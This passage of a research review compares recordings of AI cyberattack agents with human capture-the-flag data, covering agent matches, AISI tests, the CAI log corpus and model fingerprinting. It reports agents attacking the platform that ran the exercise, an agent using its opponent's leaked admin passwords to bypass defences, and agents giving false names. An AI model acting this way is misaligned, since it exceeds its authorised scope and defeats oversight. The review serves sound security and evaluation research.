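Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, and uptime decided nearly all of the other 11. Balassone and colleagues attribute three wins to stolen flags, but in two of those, each team had stolen one flag and the winner had better uptime, so flags decided only one match. Defending agents often lost uptime by changing settings unrelated to the flaw.

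People stepped in to redirect the agents and to work around a weakness in the harness, but the agents didn't always follow their advice.

In a follow-up in *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested whether better guidance would help. Their software turns an agent's log into a map of possible attacks, calculates good moves for each side and gives the agent a summary. On one machine, teams whose attacker and defender shared a map won 52.4% of games, against 28.6% for unguided teams. On another, teams with a shared map won 55%, against 15% for teams whose two agents had separate maps. These percentages are consistent with about 20 games each, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But they suggest a result depends on the harness as well as the model, so a useful recording has to identify both.

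### Six hours on larger networks

*Synthetic APTs* gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, much more time to attack, about five and a half hours. An APT, or "advanced persistent threat," is a skilled and often state-backed group of intruders. In 20 runs, Balassone and colleagues told the model to imitate one of five such groups, using instructions based on public descriptions of each group's methods. The defender, which started half an hour before the attacker, was either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller one made by Alias Robotics.

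| Network | Defender | Runs the attacker won | Average machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, about 20 machines | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 5 | 4.6 |
| Company, about 20 machines | alias2-mini | 5 of 5 | 9.8 |
| Military, about 15 machines | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Military, about 15 machines | alias2-mini | 0 of 5 | 0.4 |

The researchers conclude that network layout determined who won, because the military network separated its parts much more strictly. This is plausible, but with only two networks they can't distinguish the effect of layout from that of other differences, such as the default passwords left on the company's security software.

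The time limit may also have affected the results. An earlier study of the same two networks, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), found that an AI attacker with no opponent needed about four hours to take over the company network and about 48 hours, over several sessions, to take over the military one. An attacker would therefore probably fail to take over the military network in five and a half hours even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues respond that the attackers had run out of options and were repeating the same scans well before the end.

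Defenders noticed the attack in 13 runs, taking between eight minutes and two hours. Three attacks went unnoticed according to the text, but the table of detection times lists four. The remaining three runs have no detection time for other reasons, such as a crash. If the four unnoticed attacks count as censored observations, the median detection time is about 35 minutes.

Fast detection was not enough to stop an attacker. In the run with the most damage, the defender detected the attacker after eight minutes, but the attacker still took over 12 machines, including the defender's own. Changing default passwords before the attack helped more than fast detection. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the attacker gained control of the defender's monitoring software.

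*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also includes one successful defense, in which the defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it after 48. In another comparison, the attacker took over 11 machines with or without a defender. The defender had left default settings in place and locked itself out. Some attackers that met resistance also began attacking the system running the exercise, so a recording of only the intended targets could miss part of an agent's behavior.

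The same model and harness produced all 20 runs in *Synthetic APTs*, and every attacker began with the same basic techniques regardless of the group it was imitating, so the runs are not equivalent to 20 different attackers. The attackers made little effort to hide, much like the players at DEF CON 22. *Synthetic APTs* reports no traditional evasion techniques, although its table lists interference with security tools in at least two runs.

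After each run, the researchers had a language model turn both sides' logs into a timeline, which a person then checked against the logs. This saves a lot of work, but a reviewer is more likely to notice an error in the timeline than an event missing from it, so outside researchers would need the raw logs to check for omissions. An independent check would be especially useful because most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the harness and one of the models, although the paper declares no competing interests.

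### What the Crate logs contain

The Crate logs come from a simulated network at FOI, the Swedish defense research agency, and are open to anyone. Neither side used a language model. The attacker, Lore, chooses from a fixed pool of actions. Two of the four defenders learned by trial and error in a simulator, one followed a simple rule, and one did nothing. The logs therefore can't show how language models attack, but they are a good example of how to record an attack.

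*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports results from 134 episodes, about 30 for each defender. Each episode lasted two hours on a fictional military maintenance network with 37 machines. Every 30 seconds, the defender received any new security events and could respond by shutting down a machine or cutting it off from other parts of the network. A defender trained with false alarms performed best overall, mainly because it disabled fewer machines. The same program trained without false alarms limited the attacker's damage most, but its countermeasures caused the most disruption.

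Lore keeps a complete log of its actions, hidden from the defender. This gives researchers the ground truth that competition recordings usually lack, so they can compare an attack with the events it produced and count what the defender missed. The first episode each day used the defender that did nothing, which provides a daily baseline for what Lore achieves unopposed. When simulated users were present, another log records their actions. The files don't include packet captures, which is the main gap.

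The publishers also report faults in some episodes, where simulated users turned machines back on or where cutting off a machine also stopped it from sending alerts. A summary file marks these episodes so researchers can exclude them. The attacker's starting machine had no monitoring and was out of the defenders' reach, so the data can show whether a defender contained an intruder but not whether the defender could remove one.

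### The CAI corpus

The CAI corpus is far larger but records only one side. Mayoral-Vilches reports 230,935 session logs with about 26 million prompts, collected over 14 months. The harness sends its logs to Alias Robotics unless the user turns this off. Most sessions seem to show people directing agents, but about 68,000 ran under administrator or unidentified accounts. Mayoral-Vilches attributes these mostly to lab machines and automated systems.

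If an attack fails, the log may contain an error message, but it may not show whether a defender blocked the attack or the agent made a mistake. The corpus is therefore better for studying how people use agents than for measuring how agents perform against opponents.

Its summary statistics also need checking. Simple rules classified 36.4% of the prompts as offensive and 4.4% as defensive. A similar count of security tools shows almost seven million mentions of "nc," the short name of the networking program netcat, but fewer than 100,000 of "netcat" itself, probably because it includes the letters "nc" inside ordinary words such as "function."

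There are good reasons not to publish the logs. Users pasted passwords or access keys into 1,059 sessions and the names of live systems into 1,758. The targets, unlike those in a competition, may belong to people who never agreed to be attacked. Mayoral-Vilches presents one session as an example of criminal use.

Even so, the restriction prevents most researchers from checking Alias Robotics' claims. The company also has a commercial interest in them, since it makes specialized models that run on a security team's own computers, and the paper argues that security teams need such models.

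### Tests of newer models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested much stronger models, but mostly on networks without defenders. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. They got further when they could use more tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the researchers saw no point at which more tokens stopped helping.

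In AISI's later tests, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in three of ten. Both models are older than the GPT-6 models that, as Kovacs reported, beat AISI's hardest network.

AISI says its networks had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. Agents could therefore set off alerts without losing access or points. AISI also reports progress in steps and tokens, so researchers can't calculate first-score times from its figures as they can for DEF CON teams.

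In one of two other tests that included real defenses, AISI let agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems, with the same protection as the real ones. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. This was an authorized security check rather than a contest with a human defender, but it suggests that an organization relying on such an alerting system could miss an AI intruder.

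*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) tested agents on real web applications and simulated company networks, with security software on some machines. The agents could adapt their attacks to that software, but the paper concluded that they were not yet reliable attackers on their own. The scoring may miss partial progress and valid routes that the designers hadn't planned, so the results could underestimate the agents. Newer models have come out since.

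### What an agent leaves behind

An agent's log can contain much more than the usual recording of a human player. In the CAI corpus, each session is a single file with the instructions, the full requests to the model, its replies, the commands it ran and their output, in order. If Heron used an agent to attack Otter's shop, the log would show the agent reading the shop's code, its failed attempts and the reason it gave for trying an unusual file path. The packet capture would show only what reached Otter's server. For human players, only recordings like GAMBiT's are nearly this detailed.

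An agent's stated reasons help researchers find when it changed its approach, but its explanation of why may be incomplete or wrong. Researchers should check these reasons against the commands it ran, much as they would check a participant's notes.

An agent also pauses for different reasons than a person does. It may be waiting for the model to compute, for a command to finish or for the model's provider to accept another request. Request limits delayed the agents in the 2025 matches, in which teams were active for 6 minutes 40 seconds to 14 minutes 28 seconds. Researchers can distinguish a slow model from a slow connection if the log records these waits separately.

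The published excerpts from those matches are not good enough for studying the agents' speed, which would require the original logs. One excerpt dates a network scan to November 2024, months before the model existed, and gives the scan's running time as zero. It also lists the team's running cost at the start of the match as $3.98, the same as its final total. The researchers may have printed the excerpt from a saved session afterwards.

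Token counts are a rough measure of how much work the model did. Across the 23 matches, the agents read about 13.1 million tokens and wrote about 725,000, at a recorded cost of $194. They read far more than they wrote partly because a model usually reprocesses much of the earlier conversation at every step. Costs are harder to compare over time because companies change their prices.

Agents can also work in parallel. Each team in the 2025 matches ran two agents at once, and the attacker in *Synthetic APTs* could start more copies of itself to work on different parts of the network. Four agents attacking together for one hour do four hours of agent work. Unless the recording identifies which agent ran each command, their work will look like that of one very fast attacker.

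The record should also include the exact model version, the harness version, the instructions and any limit on time or tokens. The Mythos Preview that completed both of AISI's networks was a later version of a model AISI had already tested, so readers could not explain the improvement from the product name alone.

### Identifying the model and harness

If nobody recorded which agent carried out an attack, researchers may be able to identify it from its behavior. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that agents had to interact with to reach their goals. On two of these services, the method identified the right model out of 15 in at least 90% of runs. In a separate test, it identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs.

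When the method identified the model correctly, it was usually because the agent gave its own name when a service asked. Using only the agents' writing style, the method was right in 36% to 54% of runs, depending on the decoy and on whether the harness and task were familiar. That is far better than the 7% expected from guessing, but too unreliable to label individual attacks.

When agents lie about their names, writing style identifies them more reliably. The researchers told agents using six of the models to give a false name, and the agents did so in 92% of runs. Identification by name fell from 95% to 8%, while identification by style fell only from 81% to 77%. The classifier may do worse in practice, because in this test it had already seen the same models, harnesses and tasks.

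Harnesses leave different traces in a recording, such as how long they wait for a slow command and whether they send several requests at once. Some of the recorded timing therefore comes from the harness rather than the model. Two recordings of the same model could show different speeds because their harnesses differ in one default setting.

Competition organizers couldn't apply the method directly to old recordings, because visitors to ordinary services rarely have to write several sentences. Commands typed on a compromised machine may be a better source. Pasquini and colleagues cite a study that identified the model family from such commands in 98% of sessions, but it covered only seven models in one scenario.

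In the experiments, the method distinguished agents from one another, not from people. To find out whether it could recognize human attackers, researchers would have to record people attacking the same decoys.

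## Can a recorded competition serve as a human baseline for an AI attacker?

A recorded competition can provide a rough human baseline for how soon an attacker first breaks into a service, but it is a poor baseline for most other behavior. A human baseline is a measurement of people on a task, which researchers compare with an AI system's result on the same task. Even for speed, the comparison depends heavily on how researchers count time and effort. An agent that first scored on the game eliza in round 40 would seem to beat 18 of the 20 teams at DEF CON 22, but other ways of counting would put it 13th or 20th.

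Few papers in this field compare AI agents with people. Only 12% of the papers covered in the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) did so, while 36% compared agents with conventional tools.

### What has to match

People and AI systems should do the same task under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) applies this rule to the instructions, any worked examples, the answer format and the tools. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. The standard covers chemistry and biology, but the same details matter for hacking.

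The table applies these rules to DEF CON 22.

| Requirement | At DEF CON 22 | Obstacle to a fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | Teams attacked several services while defending their own | An agent that attacks only one service has less to do |
| Same information | Teams received captures of their rivals' attacks | An agent working alone has nothing to copy |
| Same starting clock | Play began at 10 a.m. on the first day | The opening times of most services are uncertain |
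| Same opponents | 19 rivals that could repair their services | A recording can't respond to a new attacker |
| Same success rule | A team had to redeem a stolen flag | The scoring system had faults |
| Known group of people | 20 teams that had qualified | The records don't show who worked on what |

How researchers define success can change a result by itself. On badger, a programming error kept PPP's working exploit from scoring. If researchers counted a working exploit as success, an agent that did exactly what PPP did would appear to beat PPP. In matches between AI agents, Balassone and colleagues likewise found that defense looked stronger than attack under a loose definition of success but not under stricter ones.

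Differences in how a test is run can also hide what someone is able to do. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites a distinction between performance, what a test shows, and competence, the underlying ability. This distinction applies to people as well as machines. According to Stratum 0, StratumAuhuur was 18th after the first day at DEF CON 22 even though it had broken into every service open by then. The team had gone the whole day without noticing an internal scoreboard that showed whether its own services were working.

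### An agent that scores in round 40

In Yam's data, 19 of the 20 teams scored on eliza, for the first time in rounds 32, 36, 43, 44, 46, 51, 54, 58, 58, 63, 66, 68, 82, 84, 100, 118, 118, 118 and 139. The other team, penthackon, never scored on it. Anyone can check these times in the scoring database, an 84 MB file that the organizers put in the public domain (Legitimate Business Syndicate's *2014 Finals Scorebot SQL Dump* (2015)).

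Suppose researchers rebuild eliza and give it to an agent, which steals its first flag in the 40th five-minute round after starting. Only HITCON and raon_ASRT were faster, so the agent would rank third of 21. The table shows its rank under other assumptions.

| How researchers count | Agent's place |
|---|---|
| Teams' clocks start in round 1 | 3rd of 21 |
| Eliza opened in round 11 | 6th of 21 |
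| Eliza opened in round 21 | 10th of 21 |
| Eliza opened in round 32 | 13th of 21 |
| Possible copiers left out | 3rd of 4 |
| Possible copiers' times treated as minimums | 3rd of 21 |
| Total hours of work, 30 copies of the agent against teams of eight | 15th to 20th of 21 |

#### The opening time

The agent's clock starts when it receives the service, while the teams' clocks start in round 1, whether or not eliza was open. If eliza opened at the start of round k, a team that first scored in round r needed

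r − k + 1 rounds.

If Eliza opened in round 21, HITCON needed 12 rounds to score and Dragon Sector needed 38. The agent then drops to tenth fastest. Eliza can't have opened later than round 32, when HITCON scored. If it opened in that round, the agent ranks 13th.

It is more likely that eliza opened early, since Stratum 0 reports that teams got access to their machines shortly after play began and mentions a later release only for justify. The first check of eliza in the scoring database would probably settle the question.

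If the agent had played in the contest itself, the opening time wouldn't affect its rank, because subtracting the same number of rounds from all 21 times leaves their order unchanged.

#### Copied exploits

HITCON and raon_ASRT were each the first to score with one of the two variants of the eliza exploit. The other 17 teams that scored could have copied their exploits. If researchers leave out all 17, only HITCON, raon_ASRT and penthackon remain. The agent still ranks third, but only ahead of penthackon, which never scored.

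Teams that copied exploits should still be included, however. A team that first scored with a copied exploit in round 60 had presumably not managed to write its own by then, so its unaided time would have been longer than 60 rounds. Its time can therefore be treated as censored, like that of a team that never scored. All 17 teams first scored in round 43 or later, so the agent was faster whether or not they copied, and it stays third of 21.

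The uncertainty is larger if eliza also opened late. If it opened in round 21, seven of the 17 teams scored within 40 rounds of the opening. Any of those seven might have needed more than 40 rounds without help, so the agent could rank anywhere from third to tenth among unaided teams.

Some of the 17 probably found the flaw themselves. Jeffxx describes the eliza exploits of HITCON and the Korean players as hard to replay. Researchers could also use the 2020 final, for which Order of the Overflow introduced "stealth ports" to make replaying captured attacks less important. Copying was probably less common there, but teams could still copy attacks that rivals sent in the usual way.

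#### Thirty copies against eight people

Now suppose the agent was 30 copies running at once, and one of them stole the flag in round 40. *Carnegie Mellon Team Grabs the Most Flags in DEF CON Competition* (Schaffhauser, 2014) reports that PPP could have only eight people on its team. If every team had the same limit, HITCON's 32 rounds come to at most 21 hours of combined work. The agent's 40 rounds come to 100 hours.

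Even Reckless Abandon, which took 139 rounds, used no more than about 93 hours of playing time. Ranked by total work, the agent is 20th, ahead of only penthackon. It could rise to 15th if the five teams that first scored on the second day had also worked on eliza through the night. But few teams would have put all eight people on one service, so most teams probably spent far fewer hours on eliza than calculated here.

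Thirty copies also have 30 chances to be lucky. If each has a 5% chance of scoring by round 40, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)³⁰ ≈ 79%.

The best of the 30 copies would usually keep up with the top teams, although any single copy would nearly always fail. Researchers should therefore report the result of a typical copy as well as that of the best one.

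The right count depends on the question. A company deciding how quickly to repair a flaw should look at elapsed time, because its attacker may have the money to run 30 copies at once. A researcher who wants to know whether an agent is as skilled as a person will learn more from total work or the result of a single copy.

### Objections to using old contests

#### A recording can't react

A packet capture contains a server's replies only to the attacks that people sent in 2014. If an agent sends something different, researchers have to run the service again to get a reply. In its report on the final scores, Legitimate Business Syndicate said it planned to release most of the vulnerable services, along with the scoring system. The teams' servers were small ARM computers, so a faithful copy also needs that hardware or an emulator.

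Replacing the opponents is harder, but it matters less for a first theft. According to Yam's patch times, every team was still losing eliza flags in round 131 or later. Some of those losses may have come from back doors or a different flaw, but an unrepaired copy of eliza is probably a fair substitute for at least one of the rivals an attacker would have faced in round 40.

It is not a fair substitute later in the contest. Researchers could have a script repair each service in the round when the original team seems to have repaired it, but the script would follow that schedule whatever the agent did. New human or AI defenders would respond to the agent, but they would not be the opponents that the 2014 teams faced.

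The GAMBiT experiments largely avoid this problem because participants worked on separate copies of one network, apparently without live defenders. The release by Beltz and colleagues includes the network layout, addresses and a list of the services on each machine, which should be enough to build a close imitation. An exact copy would require the commercial platform they used.

The 20 people in the control group are the best comparison because they faced no planted triggers. The agent would need the same objectives and off-limits addresses. Researchers would have to decide how to handle the hourly questionnaires, which an agent could complete in almost no time.

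#### The model may already know the answers

Stratum 0 wrote within three weeks of the 2014 final that other teams had published write-ups of almost all the challenges. The traffic, the database and Yam's thesis are also public. A model trained on this material could recall the flaw in eliza and appear much faster than the teams that had to find it.

Asking the model about eliza beforehand is a weak check, because a model that doesn't describe the flaw when asked might still recognize the code. A better check would be to repair the original flaw and plant a new one. An agent that still sent the 2014 exploit, without first finding a reason to, would probably be recalling it. But the agent's time to find the new flaw couldn't be compared with the 2014 times, so people would have to attempt the new version too.

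A model may already have seen recordings of a famous contest, and this is hard to rule out. Models are less likely to have seen recordings that require a signed agreement, such as those of the national collegiate finals, but those recordings don't show when attackers first broke in.

#### Twenty elite teams are not "humans"

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which makes sense for a test of general abilities. Such a sample would be nearly useless for eliza, because most people would never steal a flag, so almost every observation would be censored.

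*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that any claim of "human-level" performance depends on the benchmark and the people sampled. The same agent could look brilliant beside GAMBiT's participants, most of whom made little progress, and ordinary beside DEF CON finalists. A comparison should therefore name the group. Instead of "faster than human hackers", it could say "faster on eliza than most teams in the 2014 DEF CON final", which researchers can check.

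The sample is also small. If the agent beats 18 of 20 teams, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar teams it would beat runs from about 70% to 97%. This interval assumes that the teams' times are independent, which copying makes doubtful, and it does not account for the possibility that the agent would do worse on a second run. Unlike the contest, the agent can be run again, so there is little justification for reporting only one attempt.

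### Which kinds of behavior can be compared?

| Measure | Best human data | Suitable as a baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first access | DEF CON game-state data | Yes, if the service's opening time is known |
| Order of steps | GAMBiT commands and notes | Yes, on a rebuilt network without defenders |
| Attack rate | DEF CON packets | No, because it mostly reflects scripts |
| Noise | GAMBiT alerts | Only if people and agents have the same reasons to hide |
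| Reaction to being blocked | DEF CON packets and players' accounts | For individual examples only |

#### Order of steps

Some researchers already compare the order in which AI agents and people act, but without logs of what people did. *AEGIS* (2026) examined where AI attack tools got stuck and judged what a skilled tester with the same information would typically have done. One tool, Cochise, repeated the same exploit each time it lost its connection, instead of setting up a more stable one.

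The paper concludes that skilled testers try things when they are unsure, explore broadly before committing to a plan, and prepare for foreseeable problems. The agents tended to assume that an approach wouldn't work, focus narrowly, and respond to problems only after they occurred. This is plausible, but the description of human testers comes from expert judgment, and real people may also fall short of the typical expert it describes.

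A researcher could test this with the GAMBiT logs. To measure how broadly people explore, they could count the machines each participant examined before first trying to break into one, then do the same for an agent on a rebuilt network.

When a recording has no command logs, researchers would have to infer the attackers' steps from network traffic. *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* (2025) uses a language model to do this with network logs with encrypted contents, and compares the resulting timeline with one drawn from the attackers' notes. A method like this could make more competition recordings usable, but it can't recover steps that sent no traffic past the sensor.

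#### Attack rate and noise

Packet captures record the rate of attack well, but at DEF CON the rate was mostly a setting in a team's script. Another sign of this is a counter in the scoring database that seems to record duplicate submissions. It shows 158,842 for PPP, or about 66 for every flag the team redeemed, and zero for BalalaikaCr3w, although Yam found more successful exploits from BalalaikaCr3w than from any other team. BalalaikaCr3w's script probably discarded repeated flags before submitting them. An agent's attack rate would reveal just as little about its skill, although it could help a defender estimate the load on a server.

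DEF CON players had little reason to hide, and the agents in many AI tests have had none, so comparing how much noise they make would show only how each behaves when stealth doesn't matter. GAMBiT's data include alerts from the detector Suricata for each participant. Researchers could give an agent the same instructions about stealth as the participants, run it on the same network, and compare how many alerts the agent and the participants set off for each machine they take over.

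#### Reaction to being blocked

How an attacker responds to a defense is the most interesting of these measures and the hardest to extract. Jeffxx gives several examples from 2014. Many teams had put a filter that rejected certain keywords in front of their services instead of repairing them, so PPP encoded its attacks to get past the filters. When HITCON blocked the function that runs system commands, PPP switched to code that opened the flag file directly. Dragon Sector found that some teams' repairs of the e-mail service had left a small error, and wrote a second exploit for it.

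A researcher could look for these episodes in the packets and measure how long an attacker took to succeed again after the first failure. However, Yam's method finds attacks by searching for stolen flags, so it misses failed attacks. The researcher would also have to distinguish a repaired service from one that was briefly down.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes an AI agent that read its opponent's instructions on a computer they shared. The instructions contained administrator passwords, which the agent used to bypass the defenses entirely. The researchers then put the two agents on separate machines, and also had to add explicit rules to stop blocked agents from attacking the platform that ran the exercise.

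People look for such openings too, as HITCON did when it attacked a rival's own computer. Before comparing people with agents, researchers would need to set the same limits for both and enforce them the same way. If only the agent has a chance to read its opponent's passwords, its quick recovery after a failed attack doesn't show that it adapts better than a person.

### Ten professionals and several agents on one network

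The closest existing comparison, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), used a live network rather than a competition recording. Ten paid professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 machines, all working from the same type of starting machine. The better version of ARTEMIS, the study's own harness, found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second, ahead of nine of the ten people.

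The total score combined the severity of each vulnerability with the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting it. ARTEMIS's strong result doesn't depend much on combining the two. By the published figures, it would also have ranked second on severity alone, and third on either difficulty alone or the number of valid findings.

Working time was less equal. Lin and colleagues asked the professionals for at least ten hours of work. They ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours but sensibly counted only the first ten. However, the winning professional had done a lot of reconnaissance before receiving the starting machine. The top two scores were 111.4 and 95.2, so this head start could have decided first place.

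Hours of work are also hard to define. ARTEMIS ran an average of 2.8 sub-agents at once, and up to eight. The professionals' active time, measured from their typing, did not correlate with success. Some of them started scans and came back later for the results, so time away from the keyboard wasn't necessarily wasted.

The harness made a large difference. With OpenAI's GPT-5 as the model, ARTEMIS beat five of the ten professionals, OpenAI's Codex beat two, and a harness called CyAgent beat none. Claude Code refused the task, but the same Claude model worked in ARTEMIS.

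Pasquini and colleagues describe one way a harness could directly affect results. Some harnesses hide passwords in a server's reply before the model reads it. If the model then tries to log in with the masked version, the login fails. A researcher who saw only the server's log might blame the model for a failure the harness caused.

This study meets more of the requirements than any DEF CON recording, but it has no contest between attackers and defenders. IT staff monitored the network for problems, and the researchers worked with them to patch the vulnerabilities that participants found. If they patched these between sessions, later participants had fewer vulnerabilities to find. The sample was small and came from referrals and professional communities. The agents used models from 2025, so the results probably underestimate what agents can do with current models.

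No 2026 study seems to have directly compared the logs of human competitors with those of AI attackers. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* mentions a study that compares agents with professional testers on commands, delays, costs and success, but that study covers only privilege escalation, which means gaining more control over a machine after getting in.

### Entering AI in live competitions

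Researchers can enter an agent in a new contest instead of rebuilding an old one. The opponents then react to the agent, all competitors have the same time limits, and the answers can't be in the agent's training data.

In 2016, an automated system called Mayhem played against human teams in the DEF CON final and finished last. Mayhem was not a language model, but this is a rare recording of people and a machine playing the same contest. According to Legitimate Business Syndicate's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores*, teams uploaded their exploits to the scoring system instead of launching the attacks themselves. This removed differences in how often teams ran their scripts, but it also means the recording can't be used to measure how noisily each side would have attacked. The organizers offer the data for download through Legitimate Business Syndicate's *DEF CON Capture the Flag 2016*.

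In 2025, Anthropic entered its Claude models in seven competitions and published the results in *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025).

| Competition | Date | Type | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western collegiate qualifier | February 8 | Defense | 10th of 28 |
| picoCTF | March 7–17 | Puzzles | 297th of 10,460; solved 32 of 41 |
| Hack The Box AI vs Human | March 14–16 | Puzzles | 30th of 161; solved 19 of 20 |
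| Western collegiate regional | From March 28 | Defense | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF | April 4 | Puzzles | Solved none |
| DEF CON qualifier | April 12–14 | Puzzles | Solved none |
| Airbnb | June 24–26 | Puzzles | 39th of about 180; solved 15 of 30 |

These results are out of date, since much stronger models have been released. Claude also never attacked a defended system in these contests. It was the defender in the two collegiate events, and no one was defending the puzzles.

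The Hack The Box contest best shows why start times need to be aligned when comparing competitors. Claude started 32 minutes late because the researcher running it was moving into a new apartment. Speed counted toward the final ranking, and Claude came 30th. Anthropic calculated that if Claude had solved the same challenges after starting on time, it would have come 22nd overall and first instead of fourth among the eight AI teams.

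The official ranking is useful for showing how the entry did, including the mistake of the person running it, while the adjusted ranking gives a better estimate of the agent's speed. However, the adjustment corrects only Claude's time. Some human teams may also have started late, and the contest's results probably don't show which ones. In an attack-defense competition, the adjustment would be unreliable because rivals could have repaired their services during the missing 32 minutes.

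An AI's rank against human competitors can also depend on how long the contest runs. In the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and fell to 39th.

The choice of comparison group has a smaller effect in picoCTF. Claude finished in the top 3% of all registered teams and in the top 5% of the 6,533 teams that solved at least one challenge.

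Conditions differed for Claude and the human teams even when they played in the same event. In the collegiate qualifier, the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than they did the student teams. In the regional contest, Claude didn't have to defend physical devices such as security cameras, because Anthropic couldn't reproduce the students' setup. Several copies of Claude also worked on different Hack The Box challenges at the same time.

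Other conditions worked against Claude. An outdated tool for running commands hampered it in the qualifier. In the regional, it could never log in to one server because the server displayed an animated aquarium made of text characters to everyone who connected. The animation filled Claude's limited working memory, and the summary passed to the next copy left out that it had been trying to log in. A person would have ignored the animation, so this failure probably reflects the interface more than Claude's knowledge of security.

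Researchers also can't rerun a live event to find out whether an agent that came tenth was lucky, but they can test the same agent on a rebuilt service 100 times. Many strong competitors now use agents themselves, so a live contest may compare an AI system working alone with people who have AI help.
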